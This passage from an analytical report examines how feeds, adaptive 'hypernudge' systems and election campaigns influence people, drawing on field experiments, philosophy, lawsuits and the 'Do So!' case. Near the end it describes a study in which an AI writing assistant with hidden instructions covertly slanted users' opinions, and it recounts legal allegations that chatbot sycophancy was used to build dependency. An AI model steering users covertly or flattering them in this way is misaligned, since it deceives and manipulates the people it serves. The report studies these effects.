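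Hosseinmardi and others instead gave their bots the histories of real users and let some of the bots follow the recommendations. *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that these bots watched less partisan content than the people they copied. After a bot changed its habits, its sidebar recommendations became moderate within about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do.

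A bot that always clicks on the same kind of video shows what YouTube offers a single-minded viewer, while one that copies a real person's viewing and then stops choosing helps separate the algorithm's contribution from the person's own. Neither kind of bot has opinions, so an audit can't show that a feed changes anyone's mind. Audits are also hard to repeat. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that YouTube has closed the data access that many of them relied on.

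### Why the results differ

Nyhan and colleagues removed posts based on who wrote them, including many about families and hobbies, while Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostile political content. Cutting content from like-minded sources by a third might do little to change a person's view of the other party, while a much smaller change in the number of insults might do more.

The studies also measured different attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed opinions on current issues, but they found no change in partisanship. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily and that party identity may take much longer than a few weeks to change. If so, a study that measured only party feelings would have found no effect from X's algorithm.

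A comparison of two studies suggests that brief reactions to posts don't simply add up over time. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users about individual posts. Posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm expressed more hostility to the other party than those in a chronological feed, and they made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about that party. Yet Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization after users spent seven weeks with X's algorithm on. People may feel briefly annoyed by each post and get over it before the next survey. However, the studies asked different questions, and feelings about a post are easier to change than feelings about a party.

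The studies also differ in whether they added an influence or removed one. If a feed's effects fade once the feed changes, both designs should find effects of similar size. But if people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, removing it should have a much smaller effect than adding it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this could explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no effect. The explanation also fits experiments in which people leave a platform altogether and so lose the accounts they follow. In one from 2018, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, leaving Facebook reduced polarization.

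### What a few weeks can show about years

If a feed pushes a person's opinions a little every day and each push fades with a fixed half-life, the total effect levels off, as in the fading case from the start of the report. An experiment measures only the part that builds up before it ends. If the half-life is $h$ days, the share of the final total reached after 90 days is $1 - 2^{-90/h}$. The table applies this formula to two numbers from Nyhan and colleagues: 0.03, the upper end of most of their estimates, and 0.12, the size they could rule out.

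| Half-life | Share visible after 90 days | Long-run effect if 0.03 after 90 days | Long-run effect if 0.12 after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 100% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| One month | 88% | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| One year | 16% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Five years | 3% | 0.89 | 3.6 |

If influence fades within a month or so, three months are enough to show that the long-run effect is small, but if it lasts for years, a null result after three months is only weak evidence of that. The calculation is valid only if the experiment stops the feed from influencing users, which the X study gives reason to doubt.

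An experiment could easily miss a slow effect on polarization. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by 0.6 points a year over four decades. If feeds caused all of that rise, they would add about 0.15 points in three months. The smallest change that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect was 0.019 standard deviations, or roughly 0.6 points by Levy's figures, so their experiment would have missed the effect even if it had removed the cause completely. But feeds can't have caused the whole rise, because the gap had been growing for about twenty years when Facebook introduced its feed in 2006.

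Some evidence suggests that the effects level off quickly. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of 2.1 points in ten days, which would have reached about 25 points in four months if it had kept accumulating at the same rate. Stray and colleagues ran their experiment for more than four months and found an effect of 1.5 points. The two studies changed different posts on different platforms, so this isn't a clean test, but a difference that large is hard to explain unless the effects fade. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured the long-run effect, since users adjust to new algorithms within about three months. But that figure describes how people use a platform, and their opinions may take longer to settle.

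A feed that keeps showing people similar posts can sustain a shift in their opinions, up to a small limit, for as long as they use the platform, even if they forget each post within a week.

### Users who influence one another

Each experiment changed the feeds of a small fraction of users, whose friends mostly kept their old ones. Changing everyone's feed would also change what users see from each other. Less polarized users like and share posts that are less polarizing, according to research that Stray and colleagues cite, and politicians and other prominent accounts would have a reason to write posts that would rank higher under the new system. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a platform adopted their rankings, but their design couldn't measure it.

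The difference could be large. If every point of change in people's opinions led to another half point through the people around them, the total would be twice what the experiment found. If it led to another 0.9 points, the total would be ten times as large. Other users could also counteract the effect, for instance if hostile writers learned to phrase their attacks so that a classifier labeled them constructive.

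Researchers could measure how friends affect each other by changing the feeds of whole towns or groups of friends and leaving those of other towns or groups unchanged. That still wouldn't capture the incentives of a national politician, who writes for the whole country.

### Living in a society that feeds have already shaped

Someone who moves to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who learned from the algorithm what to write. The parties they vote for, the newspapers they read and the relatives they argue with have also spent years adapting to social media. The experiments therefore estimate what would happen if one person opted out today. No comparison between current users can show what that person would be like if feeds had never existed, because the control group lives in the same society.

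Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of earlier Facebook use or cumulative effects over years. They found no sign that the treatment worked differently on people who had joined Facebook earlier. That is weak evidence against a long build-up, because it shows how people responded to a change in their feeds, not how much their past use had already changed them.

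A small average effect is also compatible with large effects on a few people. If a feed moved one user in a thousand by a full standard deviation, the average would move by 0.001 standard deviations, about a nineteenth of the smallest change that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect. They tested 272 subgroup effects and found none significant, but unusually susceptible people may not share any trait that researchers record, such as age, ideology or education.

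The evidence still best supports the view that feeds have small effects on most people's political opinions. Participants in the Facebook experiment saw about 250 items a day. If each one had amplified earlier effects by 1%, as in the illustration at the start of the report, opinions would have changed drastically within days, and the change would have been obvious without a survey of thousands. It is harder to rule out that effects accumulate slowly, or that they level off at a low ceiling and last as long as the feed does. To tell these apart, researchers would need to assign new users to different feeds on the day they join, question them after a month, a year and several years, and then switch some of them back. The closest test so far is the group of X users who switched the algorithm on, and their opinions did change.

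## Hypernudging: manipulation by an adaptive system rather than a single act

The experiments on feeds compared one way of ranking posts with another. A commercial feed also keeps changing in response to its user, and Yeung (2017) argues in *‘Hypernudge’* that this gives it an unusual kind of power. A hypernudge is a choice environment that a system continuously tailors to each user, using data about that user. If it manipulates people, it may do so through changes over weeks, which a reviewer can't see on any one screen.

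### From a fixed nudge to a loop

Yeung builds on the idea of the nudge, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous in a 2008 book. A nudge is a feature of the setting in which people choose. It predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. A cafeteria that puts the salad in front of the lasagne nudges its customers, and so does an employer who enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. These nudges are the same for everyone and don't change from day to day.

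Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps to show what data adds. A driver can ignore either. The hump slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car, and it does nothing more once the driver has gone over it. If the driver ignores a suggested turn, Google Maps works out a new route from the car's position and the current traffic, then gives a new instruction.

In each round of the loop, the system collects data about what the user does, predicts how the user will respond to each thing it could show next, adjusts the screen, and records the response, which becomes data for the next prediction. Yeung points out that the company can also store the data for other purposes, and that the system can use trends among all its users to adjust what each of them sees.

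Her main example is Facebook's News Feed as it worked in the mid-2010s. The average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, so the ranking largely determined which ones they saw. People who clicked on more photos were shown more photos. Facebook's engineers changed the algorithm two or three times a week, and one change could affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects a car or two at a time.

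In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) compares the same development to a cafeteria that rearranges its counter for every customer. He adds that people stop noticing tools once they are used to them. One of his examples, from research by Sax and others, is Garmin's fitness app. When the app detects that a user has walked less than usual, it shows a graph of the decline next to a list of healthy habits for work that includes an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The graph is accurate and the list may be useful. The influence comes from combining them with the advertisement on a day when the user has a reason to feel guilty.

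### One feed with three ordinary features

Suppose Dan opens a video app four times a day. After each video he has a 20% chance of stopping, so he watches five videos per visit on average, or 20 a day. The company then adds three features. Infinite scroll removes the end of the page, autoplay starts the next video by itself, and notifications alert Dan when there is something new.

None of the three looks manipulative. Infinite scroll saves Dan from pressing a button, and a museum might use it for an online photo archive. Autoplay runs one video after another, as television channels have always done with programs. A notification that a friend has posted a video is true, and he may be glad to know. He can see all three features, none of them gives him a false belief, and he can close the app whenever he likes.

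In the table, which uses invented numbers, infinite scroll and autoplay each lower the chance that Dan stops after a video by 5 percentage points, and notifications bring him back two more times a day. In the last row, the system also learns which videos keep him watching, which lowers his chance of stopping by another 5 points.

| Version of the app | Chance of stopping after a video | Visits per day | Videos per day |
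|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 4 | 20 |
| Infinite scroll only | 15% | 4 | 27 |
| Autoplay only | 15% | 4 | 27 |
| Notifications only | 20% | 6 | 30 |
| All three | 10% | 6 | 60 |
| All three, personalised | 5% | 6 | 120 |

If each video lasts half a minute, Dan's viewing rises from ten minutes a day to half an hour. A reviewer who compared each feature separately with the plain app would find increases of a third, a third and a half. If these increases added up, Dan would watch about 43 videos a day with all three features, but he watches 60. The average number of videos per visit is 1 divided by the chance of stopping after each video, so each 5-point cut in that chance has a larger effect than the one before. Personalisation raises his viewing by a third when added to the plain app, and by half when added to an app that already has the other two features.

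The extra time doesn't show that the app manipulates Dan, since he may enjoy every minute. Under the accounts of manipulation at the start of this report, much depends on why the company kept the features and what Dan can find out about them. When a notification arrives at 9:40, he can't see that it was timed for an hour when he tends to give in.

By definition, a nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Each feature meets that condition, because Dan can ignore a notification in a second. But if he ignores notifications at lunchtime and the system starts sending them in the evening, he has to resist again when he is more tired. A system that responds to resistance can be hard to avoid even if each of its nudges is easy to avoid.

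### Who manipulates when nobody intends the result

The engineers who built infinite scroll may have wanted the app to feel quick. Another team may have added notifications because users complained of missing their friends' videos, and the personalisation came from an algorithm trained to increase viewing time. Perhaps nobody decided that Dan should spend an hour a day on the app. Susser borrows the phrase "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a product that none of them feels responsible for its effects. He thinks the teams are still responsible.

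That leaves open whether they manipulate. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One’s Own Reasons*, argues that the standard accounts of manipulation can't easily be applied here because they require a manipulative intention or attitude. In his example, Alice scrolls through a fictional platform called Sharely and sees many posts of friends at parties. She begins to feel that her own life is dull, then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. Sharely's algorithm has learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements in the evening after seeing such posts.

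Graff considers three possible holders of the intention. The first is the company, but philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members, and the company's public statements are poor evidence because it controls them carefully. The second is an individual within the company, but a harm may be foreseeable to the organisation as a whole even if no employee foresees or intends it. The third is the algorithm, but whether algorithms have intentions is even more controversial.

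Dropping the requirement altogether would make too many people count as manipulators. Suppose Alice gets a message from her friend Brandon instead of the advertisement, asking whether she would like to go to the concert. She is in the same anxious state and says yes for the same reasons, but Brandon knew nothing about her mood, so it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating her.

Pepp and others, whom Graff discusses, propose a test that separates the two cases without looking into anyone's mind. On their test, an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to affect people in that way partly explains why it occurs. Brandon would have sent his message whatever Alice's mood, whereas Sharely's timeline looks as it does because such timelines get clicks from people in her state. Like Klenk's test, this one depends on what explains an influence, but the explanation can be a training process.

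Graff thinks the proposal goes in the right direction but is hard to use, because people usually can't explain why a large neural network produced a particular output. That difficulty matters less if an experiment shows that the system changes what it displays when insecurity stops predicting clicks, since nobody then needs to explain Alice's timeline post by post. A company could run that experiment, but an outsider usually couldn't.

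### Putting someone's autonomy at risk

Graff's own proposal doesn't depend on what anyone intended. On his autonomy risk view, an online influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to negligence. A housing company whose building collapses on its tenants has wronged them whatever it intended. Someone who exposes people to asbestos does wrong even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular person's cancer. Graff doesn't say whether the influence counts as manipulation, because his aim is to identify what is wrong with it.

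For Graff, autonomy requires that a person can act for good reasons often enough, and that those reasons fit together with the person's commitments and plans. Fake news undermines the first condition, since a false claim is no reason to do anything. The concert example shows how a platform can undermine the second even when each choice is reasonable. Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Going to a concert instead is reasonable, and so is going to a party the following week. But if the platform repeatedly reaches her when she feels insecure, she may never learn any French, and she may end up feeling that the life she leads isn't hers.

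A platform can cause the insecurity or just detect it. Graff cites an internal Facebook document, leaked in 2017, in which the company claimed it could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. A thoughtful friend who noticed that Alice was feeling low would use the fact selectively, if at all, while an algorithm trained on clicks will use it whenever that gets a click.

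Explaining the recommendations would help only partly. Graff imagines that Sharely tells Alice that her activity suggests she wants livelier evenings, and Alice agrees after thinking about it. She now acts for a reason she accepts, so the first condition is no longer a problem. But the explanation doesn't remind her about French.

This account fits Ruth's case better than most. She can give reasons for leaving her job and for ringing her sister less, so a test of only whether she acted on reasons would find little wrong. Under the second condition, a reviewer can ask whether those reasons fit the plans she had. That condition has a weakness, because plans change too. If the assistant gradually altered Ruth's commitments as well as her choices, the two might fit together perfectly by the end of the year. Graff sees a version of this difficulty, so he doesn't define autonomy by inner harmony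 alone. A wife raised to defer to her husband in everything may have no inner conflict.

His view also depends on evidence that he leaves to later work. People know that asbestos is dangerous because researchers counted cancers among those exposed to it. For feeds, someone would have to show that users become substantially less able to follow their own plans than they would otherwise be, which again raises the question of what to compare them with. A related objection is that people often act without good reasons anyway. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that the platform only has to reduce it significantly. The field experiments don't settle the matter, since they mostly measured political opinions, not whether people spent their evenings as they had planned.

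### Interactions and the structures they form

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) doubt that the main wrong is done to individual users. They distinguish interactional critiques, which concern whether a company's dealings with a person violate a claim that the person has, from structural critiques, which concern what all those dealings create together. Examples of the latter are a distribution of power, or an effect that is large in total but small for each person.

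They find the interactional case against targeted advertising fairly weak. In their view, manipulation includes undermining people's power to make decisions, for instance by preying on emotions or mental shortcuts. Like Klenk, they deny that it has to be hidden. A company that matches its message to a person's known susceptibilities may well manipulate that person. But most online advertising only matches products to likely buyers, as advertisers have long done. Its effect on any one person is usually small, and people seem harder to sway when more is at stake.

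Benn and Lazar make an exception for people whose view of the world has changed a great deal through what recommenders showed them. They say these people have suffered a serious form of manipulation. In their view, the worst manipulators online are often people, and recommenders trained on engagement lead users to them because manipulative content is engaging. This can happen without the recommender persuading anyone of anything.

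The structural critique is stronger on consent. Companies usually say that users have agreed to all this. Yeung cites an estimate that people would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they encounter. She also cites the legal scholar Daniel Solove's argument that people judge each request for data separately, although much of the harm comes from the combined data. She adds that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived. When Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether emotions spread through them, it claimed that they had consented by accepting its terms of service, though few of them could have expected the experiment.

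Benn and Lazar show that consent would be a problem even if everyone read the terms. Suppose a company can accurately predict people's private traits once a fifth of its users share their data. If that many agree, a user who refuses is almost as predictable as one who accepts, because the company can apply what it learned from the others to the little data the refuser can't help giving away. Refusing then achieves almost nothing, and the only real alternative is to stop using the service. Other people's choices make each person's consent worth less, so examining one person's agreement can't reveal the problem.

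The structural critique doesn't identify any particular person whom the company has wronged, and its remedies can be as troubling as the problem. Benn and Lazar consider requiring platforms to promote accurate information over engaging falsehoods, but the same few companies would then decide what is good for people to read. Benn and Lazar conclude that the underlying problem is legitimacy, because nobody authorised these companies to exercise such power.

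Neither critique fully covers Dan's hour a day. No single interaction reveals it, but it happens to one person and would be worth worrying about even if it had no effect on society. Susser, who takes what he calls an individual approach, argues that people who shape others' choices have a special duty to protect them, and that designers should have to show that an adaptive system advances its users' interests. For Dan, that duty would cover the whole year, not just each notification.

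### Is the concept too broad, or the power exaggerated?

Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, complains that writers on hypernudging have mostly listed characteristics, such as being personalised, dynamic and hidden, without clearly defining the term. Some use it for almost any digital influence. If it covers all personalisation, it covers much that nobody objects to.

Mills gives the example of a programme that texted American high-school students about applying for financial aid. Students who hadn't started were reminded to begin, those who had started were reminded to finish, and those who had finished were reminded to check their documents. The messages were personal, but sending them took only a short computer script and an existing texting system. Mills concludes that this is an ordinary nudge. He defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and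 in response to feedback, much as hypertext is a system of connected texts.

This definition answers most of the complaint, and it explains how a hypernudge can have properties that none of its parts has. The boundary is still unclear, because the text messages also changed in response to what students did. Mills separates them from Google Maps partly by speed and range of data. Speed is a doubtful criterion when the concern is gradual change, because an app that adjusted its messages once a week for ten years could steer someone further than one that adjusted them every second for an afternoon.

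The definition also includes useful systems such as Google Maps, which responds to every wrong turn. It differs from Dan's app in who sets the goal. A driver chooses the destination and can tell on arrival whether the directions were good. Dan never chose to maximise his viewing time and has no such check. Calling a system a hypernudge therefore describes how it works, not whether it manipulates.

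The evidence is mixed on Yeung's claim that hypernudges are extraordinarily powerful. Benn and Lazar note that companies have not let outsiders measure how well their methods work, and that the big platforms' advertising revenue could come from having everyone's attention rather than from skilful targeting. The field experiments found a clearer effect on time spent than on political opinions, as one would expect if the systems are good at what companies train them to do. This gives some support to the worry that such systems take up Dan's evenings, and less to the worry that they change how he votes.

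A further objection is that users adapt. Benn and Lazar point out that repeated showings of an advertisement don't have independent chances of success. If each had an independent 1% chance, 300 showings would succeed with about 95% of people. But someone who has ignored the advertisement 299 times is probably someone it doesn't work on. People also resist when they learn how a company is targeting them.

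But a hypernudge can change after a few failures, so the outcomes of its later attempts are less closely linked than those of 300 showings of the same advertisement. It may still fail if nothing the system can show would persuade this person. Adaptation can help the influencer as well as the user. Susser describes research on Uber, whose app used to show drivers a coloured map of high demand with the exact extra pay for each area. In October 2015 the company removed the figures and kept the colours. Drivers had learned to head for the red areas when the map showed the extra pay, and with the new map Uber used that habit without promising them anything. Someone who had seen only one of the maps might not find it manipulative.

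Scholars also disagree about whether familiar political principles can deal with hypernudging. Yeung argues that liberal theory offers little basis for objecting to design that keeps people online, as long as the company discloses it and users consent. Sætra and Mills disagree in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, reinterpreting negative liberty, or freedom from interference by others, so that psychological interference can count as coercive or manipulative.

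### What courts and regulators have examined

Courts can consider a platform's design as a whole without a theory of hypernudging, and American law gives plaintiffs a reason to ask them to. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who say a platform harmed them often direct their claims at the features that deliver the posts. In a 2026 Los Angeles trial, a young woman known as K.G.M. claimed that Meta and YouTube had made her a compulsive user from childhood and damaged her mental health through features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In March the jury found both companies negligent.

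Negligence requires carelessness, not an intention to manipulate, so the problem philosophers raise about intention didn't prevent the verdict. Graff's comparison with a careless landlord follows the same reasoning. However, the verdict concerned one person's history and doesn't establish that the same features harm most of the people who use them.

In August 2026 Meta settled with US states. The settlement is not a finding that the states' claims were true. Bernard and Hendrix regard it as a landmark that may have encouraged attorneys general to take on other companies.

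European regulators can act before anyone proves an injury. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their design, including their recommender systems. The European Commission has opened proceedings under the Act against TikTok and Meta that cover addictive design. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender together. TikTok can respond before the final decision.

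On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia extended this approach to chatbots by filing eight suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that it collected and used children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims and could reach different results.

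No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The eight states used the same lawyers and much of the same text, so their suits don't amount to eight independent investigations.

The states cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. This treats the company as the one with the intention, which is the first of Graff's candidates. Judges have less trouble with this than philosophers do, because they are used to attributing intentions to companies, usually based on what employees knew and decided. The states would still need evidence of why OpenAI built its models this way, because a flattering chatbot could result from a plan to make people dependent or from training on users' approval by people who never considered its effects over a year.

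## Effects too small for one person but large for a population

Courts and regulators mostly look for people a company has harmed. Benn and Lazar's structural critique also covers influence that is small for each person but large in total. Elections are a good place to study such influence, because officials count the votes and a few thousand can decide the result.

### A campaign for not voting

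Before Trinidad and Tobago's May 2010 general election, a campaign called "Do So!" encouraged young people to cross their arms and turn away from politics. The gesture came from Percy Villafana, a pensioner who had crossed his arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property on a campaign visit. It spread on Facebook and then on walls and billboards. In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, Pham, Rubel and Castro use the case to argue that someone can manipulate a population without manipulating any particular person in it.

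SCL, the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that became notorious after the 2016 American election, was behind the campaign. Afro-Trinidadians tend to support the People's National Movement (PNM), then in government, and Indo-Trinidadians tend to support the United National Congress (UNC), then in opposition. Neither group is a majority. Alexander Nix, who later ran Cambridge Analytica, explained the plan in a recorded sales presentation. He said young people from both groups would enjoy a movement against voting, but young Indo-Trinidadians would vote anyway because their parents told them to.

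Delić and Bassant's *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed “Election Engineering” Campaign in Trinidad* reports that Warner, a UNC politician, paid for the campaign. Emails mention $62,000 for SCL and a $15,000 licence fee, and Warner's lawyer sent the firm a list of marginal constituencies. Sven Hughes, then SCL's head of elections, says he designed the campaign himself and did not aim it at any race, but a polling report SCL wrote for the UNC describes a focus on Afro-Trinidadian voters. According to a Bloomberg article on SCL's sales documents, cited in Stabroek News' *Digital deceptions* (2018), the client then announced a platform that appeared to respond to the slogans and could "claim credit" for listening to the young.

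Nix, who was selling his firm's services, said that the difference in turnout among 18- to 35-year-olds was about 40% and that this swung a very close election by about 6%. The official result gives these figures little support. According to the Political Database of the Americas' *Trinidad and Tobago / Trinidad y Tobago* (2010), the election was not close, with the UNC's coalition winning 59.81% of the valid votes and the PNM 39.50%. Overall turnout rose from 66% in 2007 to 70%. The PNM received some 13,000 to 15,000 fewer votes than in 2007, while 6% of the votes cast would be about 43,000. The opposition also had a simpler reason to do better, since its two main parties stood together in 2010. In 2007 they had stood separately and won only 15 of 41 seats with about 53% of the vote between them. The campaign may still have kept some PNM supporters at home, perhaps enough to matter in a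 marginal seat, but nobody can tell from the totals.

If Nix's 40% figure were correct and SCL had caused the effect, "Do So!" would also be a poor example of tiny influences, because it would have changed what two in five young Afro-Trinidadians did on election day.

### The arithmetic of a close race

Suppose one candidate leads another by 4,000 votes. A campaign then makes 500,000 of the leader's supporters each one percentage point less likely to vote, so that someone who was 70% likely to vote is now 69% likely. On average, the leader loses 5,000 votes, and the other candidate wins by 1,000. Researchers would need about 33,000 people in each group of a randomized trial to detect an effect of that size.

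Now suppose that something shifts a million people's chances of voting for a candidate by one percentage point each, in random directions. Most of the shifts cancel, and the typical net effect is $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 10 votes. If all the shifts go the same way, the net effect is $0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000$, or 10,000 votes. If they only partly agree in direction, the net effect falls in between.

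| Share of people shifted towards the same side | Typical net effect |
|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 10 votes |
| 51% | 200 votes |
| 60% | 2,000 votes |
| 70% | 4,000 votes |
| 100% | 10,000 votes |

Everyone moves by exactly one point in every row, so a rule that limits how far a system may move each person treats all five cases alike. Whether people move in the same direction matters more than how far each one moves. Shifts of 50 points in random directions would typically leave a net effect of 500 votes, the same as a shift of one twentieth of a point if everyone moved the same way.

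### What makes manipulation emergent

Pham and colleagues apply Klenk's account of manipulation to groups. On this account, the manipulator aims to influence the group and disregards the group's reasons. Pham and colleagues call such manipulation emergent if it also meets three conditions. It can't be reduced to the manipulation of individuals (it is holistic). It doesn't depend on which people respond (it is multiply realizable). In the example above, any 5,000 of the 500,000 supporters would do. And it involves powers or regularities that exist only at the level of the group, such as the mobilization of a movement.

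They describe two forms of manipulation, which can occur together. Stochastic manipulation reaches many people, of whom only a few are expected to change their behaviour, and those few are enough. It works better on people who already partly agree. Fragmented manipulation reaches people through local sources they trust, who may not know whom they are helping. It looks like a genuine movement, but a central group with its own agenda directs it.

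"Do So!" fits both descriptions, since SCL addressed a whole class of voters and hid behind a popular protest. So do the operations of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-supported organisation that ran fake American accounts and pages around the 2016 election. About 126 million people saw its material on Facebook. Pham and colleagues think it absurd that all of these people lost the ability to think for themselves, but still see something wrong with what the agency did to the public.

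### Manipulation or a different wrong

Nix later defended "Do So!" as a lawful protest against corruption. Pham and colleagues find this defense surprisingly hard to answer by looking only at individuals, because the movement had real support and a young person could have stayed home instead of voting for reasons they would stand by. They argue that young voters as a group had an interest in voting, and that the campaign was indifferent to this interest and damaged it.

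I think they concede too much to Nix about the individuals. Anyone who took the graffiti for the work of other young Trinidadians was mistaken about who was speaking to them, as SCL intended. Susser and colleagues would call that hidden influence, and on Klenk's account it doesn't matter how little each reader was moved. So the disguise in fragmented manipulation can already wrong people individually, and considering the group only adds up those wrongs.

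To see whether emergent manipulation picks out anything more, we have to remove the disguise. Suppose a party signs its own name to a message saying that one vote is very unlikely to decide the election, and sends it to 500,000 of its opponent's supporters. The statement is true for each reader and gives each of them some reason not to vote, but it gives them no reason as a group, because together they can decide the election. The message encourages each reader to think like one of Parfit's harmless torturers. A check on what each person was told, and on whether it was a reason for that person, would miss the manipulation, but Pham and colleagues' definition would catch it.

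Other small influences also add up across a population but seem to involve a different wrong, or none. Parties routinely remind only their own supporters to vote. If one party could remind ten times as many people as its rivals, the complaint would be about unfair power, and it would hold even if every reminder were honest. A large total effect is therefore not enough to make an influence manipulative. Warner's undisclosed money also raises the complaint about unfair power.

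Pham and colleagues think the harm is a loss of trust, which makes political decisions less legitimate. They imagine an assembly whose members all want to build, say, a school and would all contribute. Vague rumours about free riders make each member doubt the others, so each reasonably votes against a project that everyone supports. The members lack common knowledge that everyone will contribute, even though none of them is irrational or badly informed about schools.

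This explains why an attack on trust can be serious even if it hardly changes any one person. But an honest journalist who exposes a bribe also lowers trust, with good reason. Lost trust is a sign of manipulation only if whoever caused it didn't care whether the distrust was deserved. The Internet Research Agency seems not to have cared, since it built audiences on opposing sides of the same disputes.

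The definition also requires someone who aims at an effect on the group. An AI company may give millions of people the same slant without anyone intending or even noticing it. By Pham and colleagues' definition, that isn't emergent manipulation, although the votes would add up in the same way.

### Sixty-one million Facebook users

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known measurement of a tiny effect on a huge population. The experiment covered adult American users who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feeds that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures of friends,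 and 613,000 saw no message.

The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The message without faces had no effect. The researchers estimate that the version with faces brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends of the people who saw it. The direct estimate assumes that the message had no effect on unmatched users. If it worked equally well on all 60 million users, it would have brought out about 234,000 voters directly. For comparison, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

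Even an experiment of this size measured the effect only roughly. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The estimate for friends is also uncertain. Each close friend who saw the message made a person about 0.22 points more likely to vote, but chance alone could have produced an effect of up to about 0.17 points. The total depends on multiplying that small estimate by about ten close friends per person.

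Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. The raw difference in turnout was 0.17 points, which chance could explain. Adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the difference was 0.24 points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.44. They estimate that the experiment added 90,000 voters directly and 180,000 through friends. Two experiments with similar results make it fairly likely that the effect is real.

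It is less clear that the message manipulated anyone. Its purpose was plain, and a friend's vote may be a reason to think that voting is worthwhile. But the whole effect came from the faces, not the practical information, so the message may have worked through people's wish to be seen doing the right thing. The message also had no partisan direction. Live Science's *Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout* reports that, according to James Fowler, one of the researchers, it worked equally well on liberals and conservatives.

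A platform could favor one candidate by choosing who sees the message. If it raised each person's chance of voting by 0.39 percentage points, showing it to about a million of that candidate's supporters would add about 4,000 votes, not counting any effect on friends. Each recipient would see the same harmless reminder as in 2010. An inspector who looked at the screen would find nothing wrong, because the bias would lie entirely in who didn't receive the reminder.

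### Writing assistants with an opinion

An AI system can also give many people the same push by helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

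People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the other direction. Laziness doesn't fully explain this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. People who spent four to six minutes on the post still moved towards the assistant's side, though about half as far as those who hurried.

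Their answers in a survey afterwards also shifted. Of those who wrote alone, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. The assistants also shifted what people said they had thought before the task, by 0.14 standard deviations, so some people may not have realised that they had changed their minds.

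Few people noticed the slant. Of those who shared the assistant's view, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion. They doubt that good arguments explain it, because the influence was there from the first sentence and didn't grow as the post went on. They suggest that self-perception, which may also explain the foot-in-the-door effect, played a part. Because the influence didn't grow, the experiment doesn't show that it builds up within a person, but it could still add up across many people. If a tenth of the ten-point shift in the survey lasted, and a million people used the same assistant, 10,000 more of them would hold the opinion its suggestions favored.

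That "if" is a major assumption, since participants answered the survey soon after a task that took six minutes on average. Jakesch and colleagues also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. They made the assistant's slant much stronger than an ordinary product's is likely to be, with about 86% of its full sentences arguing for its side.

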